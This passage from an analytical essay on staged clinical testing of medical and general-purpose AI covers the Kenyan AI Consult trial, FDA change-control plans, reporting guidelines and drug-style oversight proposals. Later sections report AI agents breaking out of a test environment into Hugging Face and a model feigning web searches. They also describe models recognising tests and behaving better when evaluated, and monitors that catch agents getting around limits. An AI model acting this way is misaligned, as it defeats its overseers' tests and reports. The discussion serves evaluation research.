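Newer models could also be better at conversation. A model that asks three good questions before it answers would draw out some of the symptoms people omit, and one that names a single likely condition and a clear next step would give them less to choose from. The conditional answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from 2026 models look like a move in this direction. But the models were replying to single messages, so the researchers could not see whether a patient would do the check and come back with the result. Bean and colleagues thought newer models might either help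 real users more or widen the gap. Repeating their experiment with a current model, the same ten scenarios and new participants would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### Can a high score justify skipping early live use?

A developer whose model beats doctors on hundreds of cases may, with some reason, see little point in a small, slow study in one clinic. If the model really is better, every month of delay keeps better care from patients, and a study with 50 people will not prove a benefit anyway. Chatbots on the open market have also already gone through early live use. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least once a month.

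The faults that make users' results differ from a model's score are common, and a small study is good at finding common faults. In more than half of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user gave too little information at the start. A developer who goes straight to a large trial may discover such a fault only after two years, if at all.

A test like Bean's, with volunteers and written cases, is a sensible step before any patient is at risk, and drug testing has no equivalent. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions once a model succeeds in this kind of test. The test can't replace the first live study, because volunteers don't bring their own symptoms, fears or reasons to avoid a hospital.

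Google has taken roughly this route. After studies with actors, several of its researchers worked with doctors in a real clinic on *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). In a study of this kind, a doctor who sees the patient after the chatbot can compare the two histories and note what the patient did not tell the chatbot. Researchers could phone a week later to find out whether the patient followed the advice.

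## How can a trial stay informative when the model keeps changing?

A randomised trial estimates the effect of the version it tested, and the developer may have replaced that version before the results appear. AI Consult's trial was fast by medical standards. It enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and the journal received the report that December, accepted it on 2 June 2026 and published it the same month. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and launched a free ChatGPT for clinicians, as Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in April 2026.

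Treating and following the patients took just over three months, and analysis, writing and peer review took another ten. Publishing a preprint would therefore have saved more time than running a smaller trial.

Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and call their result a "temporal benchmark", a record of what one model achieved at one time. That description fits the quality of the advice better than it fits the rest of the result. Most red alerts were already sound, yet officers fully followed only about a fifth of them. Perfect advice would improve at most 82 of the 1,000 alerts the expert panel reviewed, though a newer model might also catch mistakes that GPT-4o missed. Clinicians' habits probably change more slowly than models, so the trial is still useful evidence about how officers respond to alerts.

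### Planned, unannounced and continuous changes

In a planned update, the developer chooses what to change and when, as Penda did when it replaced the button with automatic checks. The team can test the new version first and record which patients came before the switch and which came after.

A supplier can also change a hosted model without telling its customers. Penda's record system, for example, sends the officers' notes, without names, to OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than to Penda's own copy. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) warns that models with similar names can differ considerably, for example in their safety filters or attached tools. If a supplier changes one of these during a trial, the researchers may unknowingly test two interventions.

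The AI Consult report shows how hard it is to check afterwards which model version a trial used. It gives the version date as "May 2025", which may be a misprint for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. If so, the model was already two years old when the results came out. Including OpenAI's full dated name for the version would have settled the question.

Continuous learning means that a system keeps training on new data while people use it, so its behavior may change from one week to the next. CONSORT-AI left such systems out in 2020 for lack of examples in health care, though Liu and colleagues promised to address them in a later version.

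That reason is weaker now. American guidance on AI devices covers automatic updates, although its worked examples are hypothetical and none describes software that retrains itself. Language models have also blurred the boundary between fixed and continuously learning systems, because a chatbot that draws on earlier conversations or searches a growing collection of documents can give new advice without retraining. A revised CONSORT-AI should cover these changes as well as continuous learning in the strict sense.

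### Freezing the version or replacing it by rule

The simplest approach is for researchers to fix the dated model version, the prompt, the settings and the alert thresholds before the first patient joins, and keep them unchanged until the trial ends. Everyone in the AI group then gets the same intervention, which makes the result easy to interpret.

The drawback of freezing the model is that patients get advice from an ageing version, and known faults remain unless the protocol allows repairs. Researchers who rent a model also depend on the supplier to keep it available. They can avoid this by downloading a model and running it on their own computers, but that requires suitable hardware, and the best model may not be available to download.

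Alternatively, researchers can test a class of tools. The protocol might define the intervention as automatic advice from any language model that passes certain tests. To replace the current model, a new one might have to do at least as well on 500 stored cases, give unsafe advice no more often and answer within three seconds. Someone who has not seen the trial's results should decide whether to replace the model, so that a month of poor results cannot influence the decision.

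The comparison stays fair because patients keep joining the control group throughout the trial. The trial then estimates the effect of a policy of using approved models and updating them according to a rule, which is closer to what a clinic would do.

The drawback is that the average may describe none of the models. Suppose each group has 8,000 patients, and the AI group switches models halfway. In the first half, treatment fails for 88 patients with AI and 80 without. In the second half, it fails for 56 with AI and 80 without. Overall, the AI group has 10% fewer failures, but the first model may have done nothing and the second may have cut failures by 30%. Analysing the halves separately would show this, but with confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

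### Adding and dropping models during the trial

A platform trial continues under one protocol while researchers add and drop treatments, usually with a shared control group. The British RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 drugs this way. It dropped hydroxychloroquine, which did not help, and found that dexamethasone reduced deaths. In a platform trial of AI, researchers might randomly assign clinicians to the current model, a new model or no AI. They should compare each model only with control patients from the same months, because illnesses and staff change over time.

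A trial is adaptive if its design changes in response to its results, under rules set in advance. For example, researchers might drop a model if an early analysis shows it is unlikely to help. Repeated analyses need stricter statistical thresholds. If researchers check five times at the usual 5% level, a model with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one at least once. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%.

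A platform trial avoids setting up a new trial for every model, but it still needs enough patients for each one. At the pace of the AI Consult trial, enrolling the 32,400 patients needed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about nine months. Comparing two models requires even more patients. If the current model has already lowered the rate to 1.75% and the new one lowers it to 1.5%, a trial needs about 40,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering.

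Platform trials are therefore most practical for outcomes that are common and quick to measure, such as errors in notes. If a platform trial of mammogram readers counted interval cancers, as MASAI did, researchers might add a third model before they had results for the first. Clinicians can also carry over what they learned from one model when they move to another group, so some should stay in the control group throughout.

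### Running each update silently

A clinic can check each update with much less work by repeating the silent evaluation. It runs the old and new models on the same current cases and hides the new model's output from the doctors treating those patients. Other doctors then review the cases in which the two models disagree, without knowing which model gave which answer. If the models disagree on 200 of 2,000 cases, the reviewers can learn most of what has changed by reading those 200. They should also read a sample of the rest, because both models may make the same mistake.

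A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team first needs to know how often two runs of the old model differ. If they differ on 60 of the 2,000 cases, many of the 200 disagreements may not be due to the update.

The team should also run both models on the first draft of the notes. By the end of a visit, the officer may already have corrected the notes in response to the old model, and a new model that reads the corrected notes will find fewer mistakes.

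As with the first silent run, the clinic will still not know how clinicians will respond to the advice.

### Change plans approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the company can then make the covered changes without a new application for each.

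The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. If the retrained model passes, the company updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

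Comparing each update with the original version prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each 510(k) device is compared only with its predicate.

Change plans let companies improve products quickly while committing them to tests chosen beforehand. But the 2024 edition recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, and the device must keep its intended use. These limits suit retraining a mammogram reader better than replacing GPT-4o with a model whose abilities are still unknown. Passing the planned tests also doesn't necessarily show that patients benefit, since many of the examples measure only accuracy.

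Most makers of AI devices do not use change plans, according to a research letter by Dabek and colleagues that Eglovitch (2026) describes in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists planned final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general.

There is little precedent for language models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In March 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's app for patients, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

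### Monitoring after the update

Monitoring is the main defence against unannounced changes. A clinic can send the same 200 invented cases to the model every night and look for a sudden shift in the answers. It can also track live figures, such as the share of red alerts. Penda has about 1,100 visits a day, so one day's data would probably be enough to detect a fall in that share from 40% to 35%.

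These checks are easy to run, but they show only that something has changed. Harm to patients takes longer to detect. Penda would need to follow up about 6,600 patients to notice a rise in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.5%, even ignoring clustering. Even then, a flu outbreak might have caused the rise, rather than the model. For planned updates, the clinic can separate the model's effect from other causes by giving the new version to a random half of clinicians for the first few weeks.

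If the update causes harm, the clinic needs a way to return to an earlier version. In its 2024 edition, the FDA suggests that companies consider criteria for doing so. A clinic that rents its model can go back only if the supplier still offers the old version.

### A worked example

Suppose Penda replaces GPT-4o with a newer model but keeps the same prompt, alert colours and record system. The table shows how this would affect the earlier evidence.

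| Earlier evidence | Does it still apply? | What Penda should do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice should arrive before the officer explains the plan | Yes | Keep the timing of the checks |
| Answers take under three seconds | No | Test the speed at the busiest hour |
| Most red alerts are safe and appropriate | No | Run the new model silently and have doctors review it |
| GPT-4o misread "FGC" and Nairobi oxygen levels | As a warning | Test the new model on the same cases |
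| Officers fully follow about a fifth of red alerts | Partly | Try the new model with a few officers |
| The trial found no clear effect on treatment failure | Not for the new model | Use the failure rate to plan another trial |

Penda runs both models silently on 2,000 first drafts. GPT-4o gives 800 red alerts and the new model gives 500, with 450 cases flagged by both. Doctors review the 350 cases that only GPT-4o flagged and the 50 that only the new model flagged. They find that 310 of GPT-4o's 350 alerts concerned trivial gaps in the notes and 40 warned of real dangers. Of the new model's 50, 30 warned of real dangers.

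The new model would therefore interrupt officers 300 fewer times but miss ten more dangers overall. The doctors notice that most of the 40 lost warnings concerned drug doses for children, so Penda adds examples of such warnings to the prompt. It then tests the new prompt on different visits, since success on the same 2,000 might only show that the prompt fits those visits.

If the new prompt works, ten officers use the model for four weeks. They may take alerts more seriously now that there are fewer of them, or they may feel too reassured when no alert appears. If there are no problems or large changes in behaviour, Penda can give the model to a random half of its officers and then to everyone. Penda would need another large trial before claiming that the new model improves patients' recovery.

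Which evidence goes out of date depends on what changed. When Penda moved from the button to automatic checks, the tool still ran on GPT-4o, so the earlier reviews of its advice remained partly relevant. But the figures on how often officers used the button were little help in predicting how they would respond to automatic alerts.

### Guidelines for language models

To decide whether old evidence still applies, readers need to know exactly what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to state the AI system's version, but a language model's answers also depend on its prompt and settings. Three newer reporting guidelines cover more of these details.

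TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction models to language models. *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, by Huo, Collins and colleagues, explains that it covers work from building a language model to using one to summarise records or predict patient outcomes. TRIPOD-LLM's developers plan to update it periodically as the technology changes.

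CHART covers studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and assess the answers. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) report that they had reviewed 137 such studies and that fewer than 40% gave key details of how the researchers questioned the chatbot, such as the date and the number of prompts. Under CHART, which has 12 items with 39 subitems, researchers should identify the model, explain how they developed the prompts, and state when and where they asked the questions. The date matters because the same chatbot may run on a different model a month later.

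REFINE, published in February 2026, has 44 items and covers language models and other large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It includes sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how a model chooses among possible next words. The lower the temperature, the more the model favours the most likely words and the less its answers vary. AI Consult used a temperature of 0.1, which makes its answers fairly consistent but does not guarantee identical ones.

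Each case is also worth running more than once because a model's answers vary randomly. Suppose a chatbot correctly sends a patient with chest pain to hospital in nine of ten runs. A study that runs this case once will probably record a correct answer and miss a dangerous fault. CHART requires authors to report the sample size, including the number of independent responses, and REFINE has a section on controlling random variation.

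REFINE has weaknesses of its own. About 68% of its developers specialised in AI for radiology, and the team did not test the checklist with outside users before publishing it. They plan to review it every two years, but new models are released more often than that.

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART mainly cover in silico evaluation. CHART excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time, although its developers plan extensions. REFINE can accompany other study designs, so a trial team would use it to report the model and CONSORT-AI to report the trial, and a team doing an early live study could combine it with DECIDE-AI. REFINE also includes items on workflow, misuse and failures in clinical use, but none of the three guidelines is designed specifically for silent evaluation or long-term monitoring. Because they are reporting guidelines, they also do not settle how much a team must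 retest after an update.

A model can become unavailable even when the trial that tested it is fully reported. Penda and its software supplier offer other groups a demonstration copy of AI Consult for up to three years after publication, at $700 plus up to $500 a month. The copy needs GPT-4o, and OpenAI decides how long that model stays available.

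## Which parts of staged clinical testing could be used for general AI systems?

The medical stages are designed for products with a stated intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Lawyers, AI researchers and the head of OpenAI have still proposed drug-style oversight for such models. Much of the debate is about approval, a regulator's power to keep a product off the market. Another question is which tests make sense for a model that can write an essay, advise a patient or operate a computer.

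### Proposals and objections

Many of the proposals appear in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Andrew Tutt, who proposed an "FDA for algorithms", argued that black-box algorithms resemble complex drugs and could cause similar crises. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell wanted a body with the FDA's authority that would examine some algorithms more closely than others, just as the FDA is stricter with drugs than with food supplements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American senators that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. These models would first have to pass safety tests, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

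Altman's tests cover only danger. The AI Now Institute thinks regulators should also ask for evidence of benefit, as the FDA does with drugs, because nobody can decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) sets out a more detailed plan, based on published research and interviews with 20 experts. A regulator would have to approve a foundation (general-purpose) model before its release, and high-risk applications built on it would need a second approval. Outside auditors would check the model, and developers might also test it under real conditions in a restricted setting, or sandbox. The institute wants the model itself to be approved because one fault could affect the thousands of products that may depend on it.

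The institute also sees limits to the comparison. The cost of compliance could drive out small companies, and regulators may depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow use, so its methods may miss unexpected abilities and harms that spread through society.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject an FDA for algorithms. They predict that licensing would cause "technological stagnation" and end the United States' lead in computing. They object to compulsory approval, so a company could agree with them and still test its models in stages.

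The AI Now Institute takes no position on a new agency. It thinks that FDA-style rules work best for a particular application, where researchers can check whether a product is safe and effective. For the underlying model, it doubts that anyone can list the possible harms in advance, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain the conditions that drug approval relies on. The regulator can identify the product, which is a particular molecule, and the company testing it. Trials are hard to hide. Researchers also know most of what can go wrong and have standard ways to measure it. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers routinely test for liver damage.

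Advanced general-purpose models fit these assumptions badly. It is unclear whether the product is the model, the chatbot or the software that another company builds with it. No one can estimate the probability of a harm that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to solve some of these problems, and they do not conclude that approval is impossible.

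Their analysis also suggests a weakness in voluntary testing. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because regulators demand stronger evidence than the companies would need to convince themselves. AI developers can copy the stages without a regulator, but they will be under less pressure to complete them, as surgeons' patchy use of the IDEAL framework suggests.

### What developers already do

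*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), from Google's health researchers, divides evaluation into development of the base model, development of a product and monitoring after release. This sequence partly resembles staged clinical testing. Near the end of the second phase, a team may run the product silently, pilot it in a clinic or release it in steps, while studying how users learn to work with it.

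They call the three phases a map "rather than a rigid sequence", and want the clinical and development teams to choose pass marks for each application. Varying the marks makes sense, since a chatbot about sleep needs less evidence than one about chest pain. But a team that wants to release its product may set an easy pass mark, or lower it after a poor result. Publishing the mark before the test, as the MASAI investigators did with their safety limit, would make any later change visible.

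OpenAI's stages focus more on containing the model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI had tightened these safeguards after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all tool use by models inside the company.

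A model that can operate computers may harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Drug testing has no close parallel, because a new compound in a laboratory freezer harms nobody, so the first volunteer is the first person who needs much protection.

OpenAI's staff stage resembles an early live evaluation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it reports that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer. It also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor before redeploying the model.

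DECIDE-AI gives this as an aim of small live studies. But AI company staff, unlike most users, know what a model can do and how to instruct it, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a worried parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever. OpenAI would learn more by including a few hundred ordinary users before a full release.

### A silent run for a chatbot

OpenAI has also developed a test that resembles silent evaluation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed such use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted instances of known kinds. After the new model's release, the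 researchers made the same counts in real conversations and compared them with their forecasts.

They did this for GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared the simulation with an older kind of test made up of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Both methods covered forbidden content, such as sexual material. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

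The exact rates were harder to forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so the previous model's rate was already a close estimate. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, the simulation was more accurate in eight.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, and they may be able to reduce those differences. A silent run in a hospital avoids much of this problem because the model receives the live data.

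Models that operate tools are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. A judge model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

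Outsiders can run a weaker version without the company's data. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted in 63.9% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly check a developer's claims.

Like a hospital's silent run, the simulation cannot show what users do with an answer, such as whether they take a wrong dose.

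### Feature by feature

| Feature of medical testing | Does it carry over? | Main change or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Widening exposure in steps | Yes | Developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Stated intended use | Partly | Developers need a list of uses, and no list will be complete |
| Chosen outcome | For one use at a time | No single outcome suits every use |
| Live study of users | Yes | The people affected may not be the users |
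| Version records | Yes | Records must cover prompts, tools and filters |
| Error analysis | Yes | There are too many conversations for people to read |
| Comparison group | For one use at a time | Some harms reach people outside the study |

Releasing a model in increasingly large steps limits the damage from faults that someone will notice quickly. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 50,000, a developer who goes straight to 10 million conversations should expect about 200 cases, while a first step of 100,000 conversations should produce only about two.

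Detecting slow harms takes time as well as many users. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) point out in *CIRCLE* that the psychological effects of relying on chatbots build up over many conversations. A two-week step would miss them even with a million users. The developer should decide beforehand how long each step will last and which findings would stop the release. These measures don't help once people can download the model and run it themselves.

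**Intended use.** Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues replace the single intended use with "critical user journeys", each describing a user, a goal and the steps the user takes. In one, a member of the public types in symptoms to learn what might be causing them, and the main danger is that the model fails to mention a sign that the person needs urgent care. In another, a clinician uses a model to draft a discharge summary, and the main danger is an invented or missing fact. Testers also have to consider likely misuse.

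A journey can serve much of the purpose of an intended-use statement, because researchers can use it to decide whom to recruit and what to measure. But a set of journeys would leave some kinds of conversation untested. If a developer tested 50 journeys that made up 95% of conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 5 million a day that didn't resemble any test.

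**Outcomes.** Once researchers have chosen a journey, they can choose an outcome, though the Kenyan trial shows that this can be difficult even within primary care. Google's framework measures accuracy, safety and usefulness for every journey. These can conflict, since an accurate answer may give someone the details needed for self-harm. All three are judgements about the model's answers, like the ratings of notes in Kenya. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues hope that monitoring will eventually extend to people's health.

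For some risks, developers are still deciding how to measure harm. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but its method for judging harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, is at an early stage.

**Users.** Bean's participants left out symptoms and Penda's officers ignored alerts, and testing the model alone would not have revealed either problem. Studies that observe users could also work for models that help lawyers, teachers or managers. The AI Now Institute adds that the person using a system is often not the person it affects. A manager who uses a model to sort job applications may be happy with it even if it wrongly rejects good applicants. DECIDE-AI already covers patients and users separately, so researchers could keep that part of the checklist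 almost unchanged.

Trial teams already need fuller version records for language models than for older software. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also have companies tell the public which model a product uses. Otherwise, a teacher who reads that a model gives bad advice can't know whether the school's homework app uses it.

Williams and colleagues handled errors more strictly than CONSORT-AI requires. They fixed the definition of each misbehaviour before counting it, and used the same definition after release. The weakness is that a model did the counting, and it often needed to read the other model's written reasoning to recognise deception. That reasoning may become less revealing in future models. People should check a sample of the counting model's decisions, including conversations it judged harmless.

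**Comparison groups.** A company that releases a model in steps can choose the first users at random and compare them with those still waiting. Penda did this with its clinical officers. The comparison will be less clear if people in the waiting group use a rival chatbot.

Comparing users also misses harm to anyone else. Suppose one person in the trial uses the model to write 1,000 fraudulent emails. The victims are in neither group, so the trial may record only that the user was satisfied. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits AI poorly partly because harm can spread from one person to another. Vaccine researchers sometimes randomise whole towns because infections spread, but fraudulent emails can easily reach people in other towns.

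### How much can a trial say about rare harms?

The Kenyan trial's analysis included 4,693 patients in the AI group, and reviewers attributed none of their serious events to AI Consult. The tool could still cause serious harm, and a simple formula gives an upper estimate of how often.

Suppose that the tool seriously harms a share *p* of patients, and that each patient's risk is independent of the others'. The chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

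(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which is about 0.05 when *np* is 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 4,693 patients, the bound is about 0.00064, or 1 in 1,560. If 100 million people used the tool at that risk, about 64,000 would be harmed. The true number could be zero, but the trial cannot rule out 64,000. Reducing the bound to one in a million, or 100 cases among 100 million users, would take a trial of 3 million patients with none harmed.

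The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judged every case correctly. Agweyu and colleagues report that 14 patients in the AI group died or went into hospital. If the tool had caused just one of those events, the upper bound would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 990, which is about 101,000 cases among 100 million users.

Clustering weakens the bound further. Only 52 officers treated the patients, about 90 each, so the patients were not independent. How readily an officer accepts bad advice can affect the risk to all of that officer's patients, so 90 patients treated by one officer provide less information than 90 patients treated by 90 different officers.

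If the factor of 1.5 that the researchers used to plan the trial applies here, the 4,693 patients provide as much information as about 3,130 independent ones. The bound then becomes about 1 in 1,040, or 96,000 cases among 100 million users. But the researchers chose that factor for treatment failure, and serious harm may depend more heavily on the officer. At the extreme, if an officer's habits alone decided whether patients were harmed, the trial would in effect be a study of 52 officers, and it could rule out only that more than about 6% of officers were unsafe with the tool.

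The formula also applies only to future users who resemble Penda's officers and patients, so it gives no bound for someone in another country who asks a chatbot about mixing cleaning products.

### Uses that no trial covered

When doctors prescribe a drug for a condition that its trials did not cover, those trials are still informative about many of its side effects because the compound is the same. A general AI model, by contrast, can help with a recipe in one conversation and a chemistry problem in the next. Once a company connects it to email or a bank account, its mistakes can have consequences that were impossible when it could only write text. Evidence that it gives good recipes is almost no help in deciding whether it should send payments.

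Trials of ordinary users will also miss most people who want to cause harm. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a cyberattack, a trial of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and that person would probably behave well while researchers were watching.

Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure will happen, because testers are much more persistent than most users. Trials measure ordinary use better, so neither method can replace the other.

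The Brussels think tank CFG considers testing before release necessary but not enough, partly because dangerous abilities may appear only after release. It wants policymakers to consider regulation before development begins. That could limit what companies build, but regulators would have to decide with even less evidence about what a model can do.

### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave better if something in the prompt shows that it is being tested. The results would then make it look safer than it is.

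Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of traditional test, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

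The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. They found such statements in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests for deception and cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These thoughts were also judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears.

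Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better, so drug researchers often give the control group an identical dummy tablet. Similarly, using real conversations in a test can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

A simpler advantage of live trials is that the model's inputs can look the same as in ordinary use. AI Consult received notes from ordinary visits, and presumably nothing in them showed that a patient had joined a trial. Live studies may therefore be more valuable for general-purpose models than the comparison with drugs suggests.

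Reading a model's reasoning may not remain a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, researchers may no longer be able to tell whether it behaved well because it noticed it was being tested.

### Testing applications, combining evidence and monitoring

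The AI Now Institute proposes dealing with the endless uses of general AI systems by testing each application separately. Schwartz and colleagues show how this might work for a school chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and families first say what concerns them, such as teachers and pupils letting the chatbot make decisions for them. Researchers turn these concerns into something they can observe, such as whether people still check the material themselves, and test it in realistic use. They analyse the results, explain them to the school and continue to monitor the chatbot. Using the same measures in several schools would show whether a problem was local.

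This approach restores the users, setting and outcome that a medical trial needs. But a trial as large as the one in Kenya for each of 1,000 applications would need nearly 10 million participants, so large trials make sense only where mistakes could be serious. Testing only the applications would also waste effort when the fault is in the model they share. If a model confuses milligrams with micrograms, one good test of the model could protect every product that uses it. This strongly supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan to examine both the model and its riskiest applications.

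Another reply is to combine trials with other evidence. Aviation companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A safety case for a health chatbot might use simulated conversations to estimate how often it gives a wrong dose, and a live study to find out how often people notice the error. Red-teaming would cover deliberate attempts to get dangerous advice. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as aviation's is difficult because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

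Combining methods can also help with rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about medicines for infants, which make up one conversation in 1,000. Within that group, the rate is one in 10,000, so a sample of 1 million such conversations should contain about 100 failures. Researchers can divide the rate they find by 1,000 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future simulations, but it works only if researchers already suspect where the failures are.

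One weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence. An outside auditor with access to the model could look for evidence the developer left out.

The remaining reply is to monitor models after release, when far more people use them than any trial could include. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and wants both developers and hosting companies to suspend or withdraw harmful models. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA loses much of its power once a product is on the market. A promise to monitor is therefore a poor substitute for tests a company could have done before release.

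Some monitoring can prevent harm as well as record it. OpenAI added a monitor for long tasks that tracks everything the model does in a session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Harm to health is harder to detect, because the company sees the conversation but not what happens afterwards. Someone who follows bad advice and ends up in hospital may never tell the chatbot. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that complaints and serious incidents will probably not be enough to rely on, and that the necessary data may be divided between organisations. A developer could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them a few weeks later, as Penda did by phone, though most of its patients did not answer.
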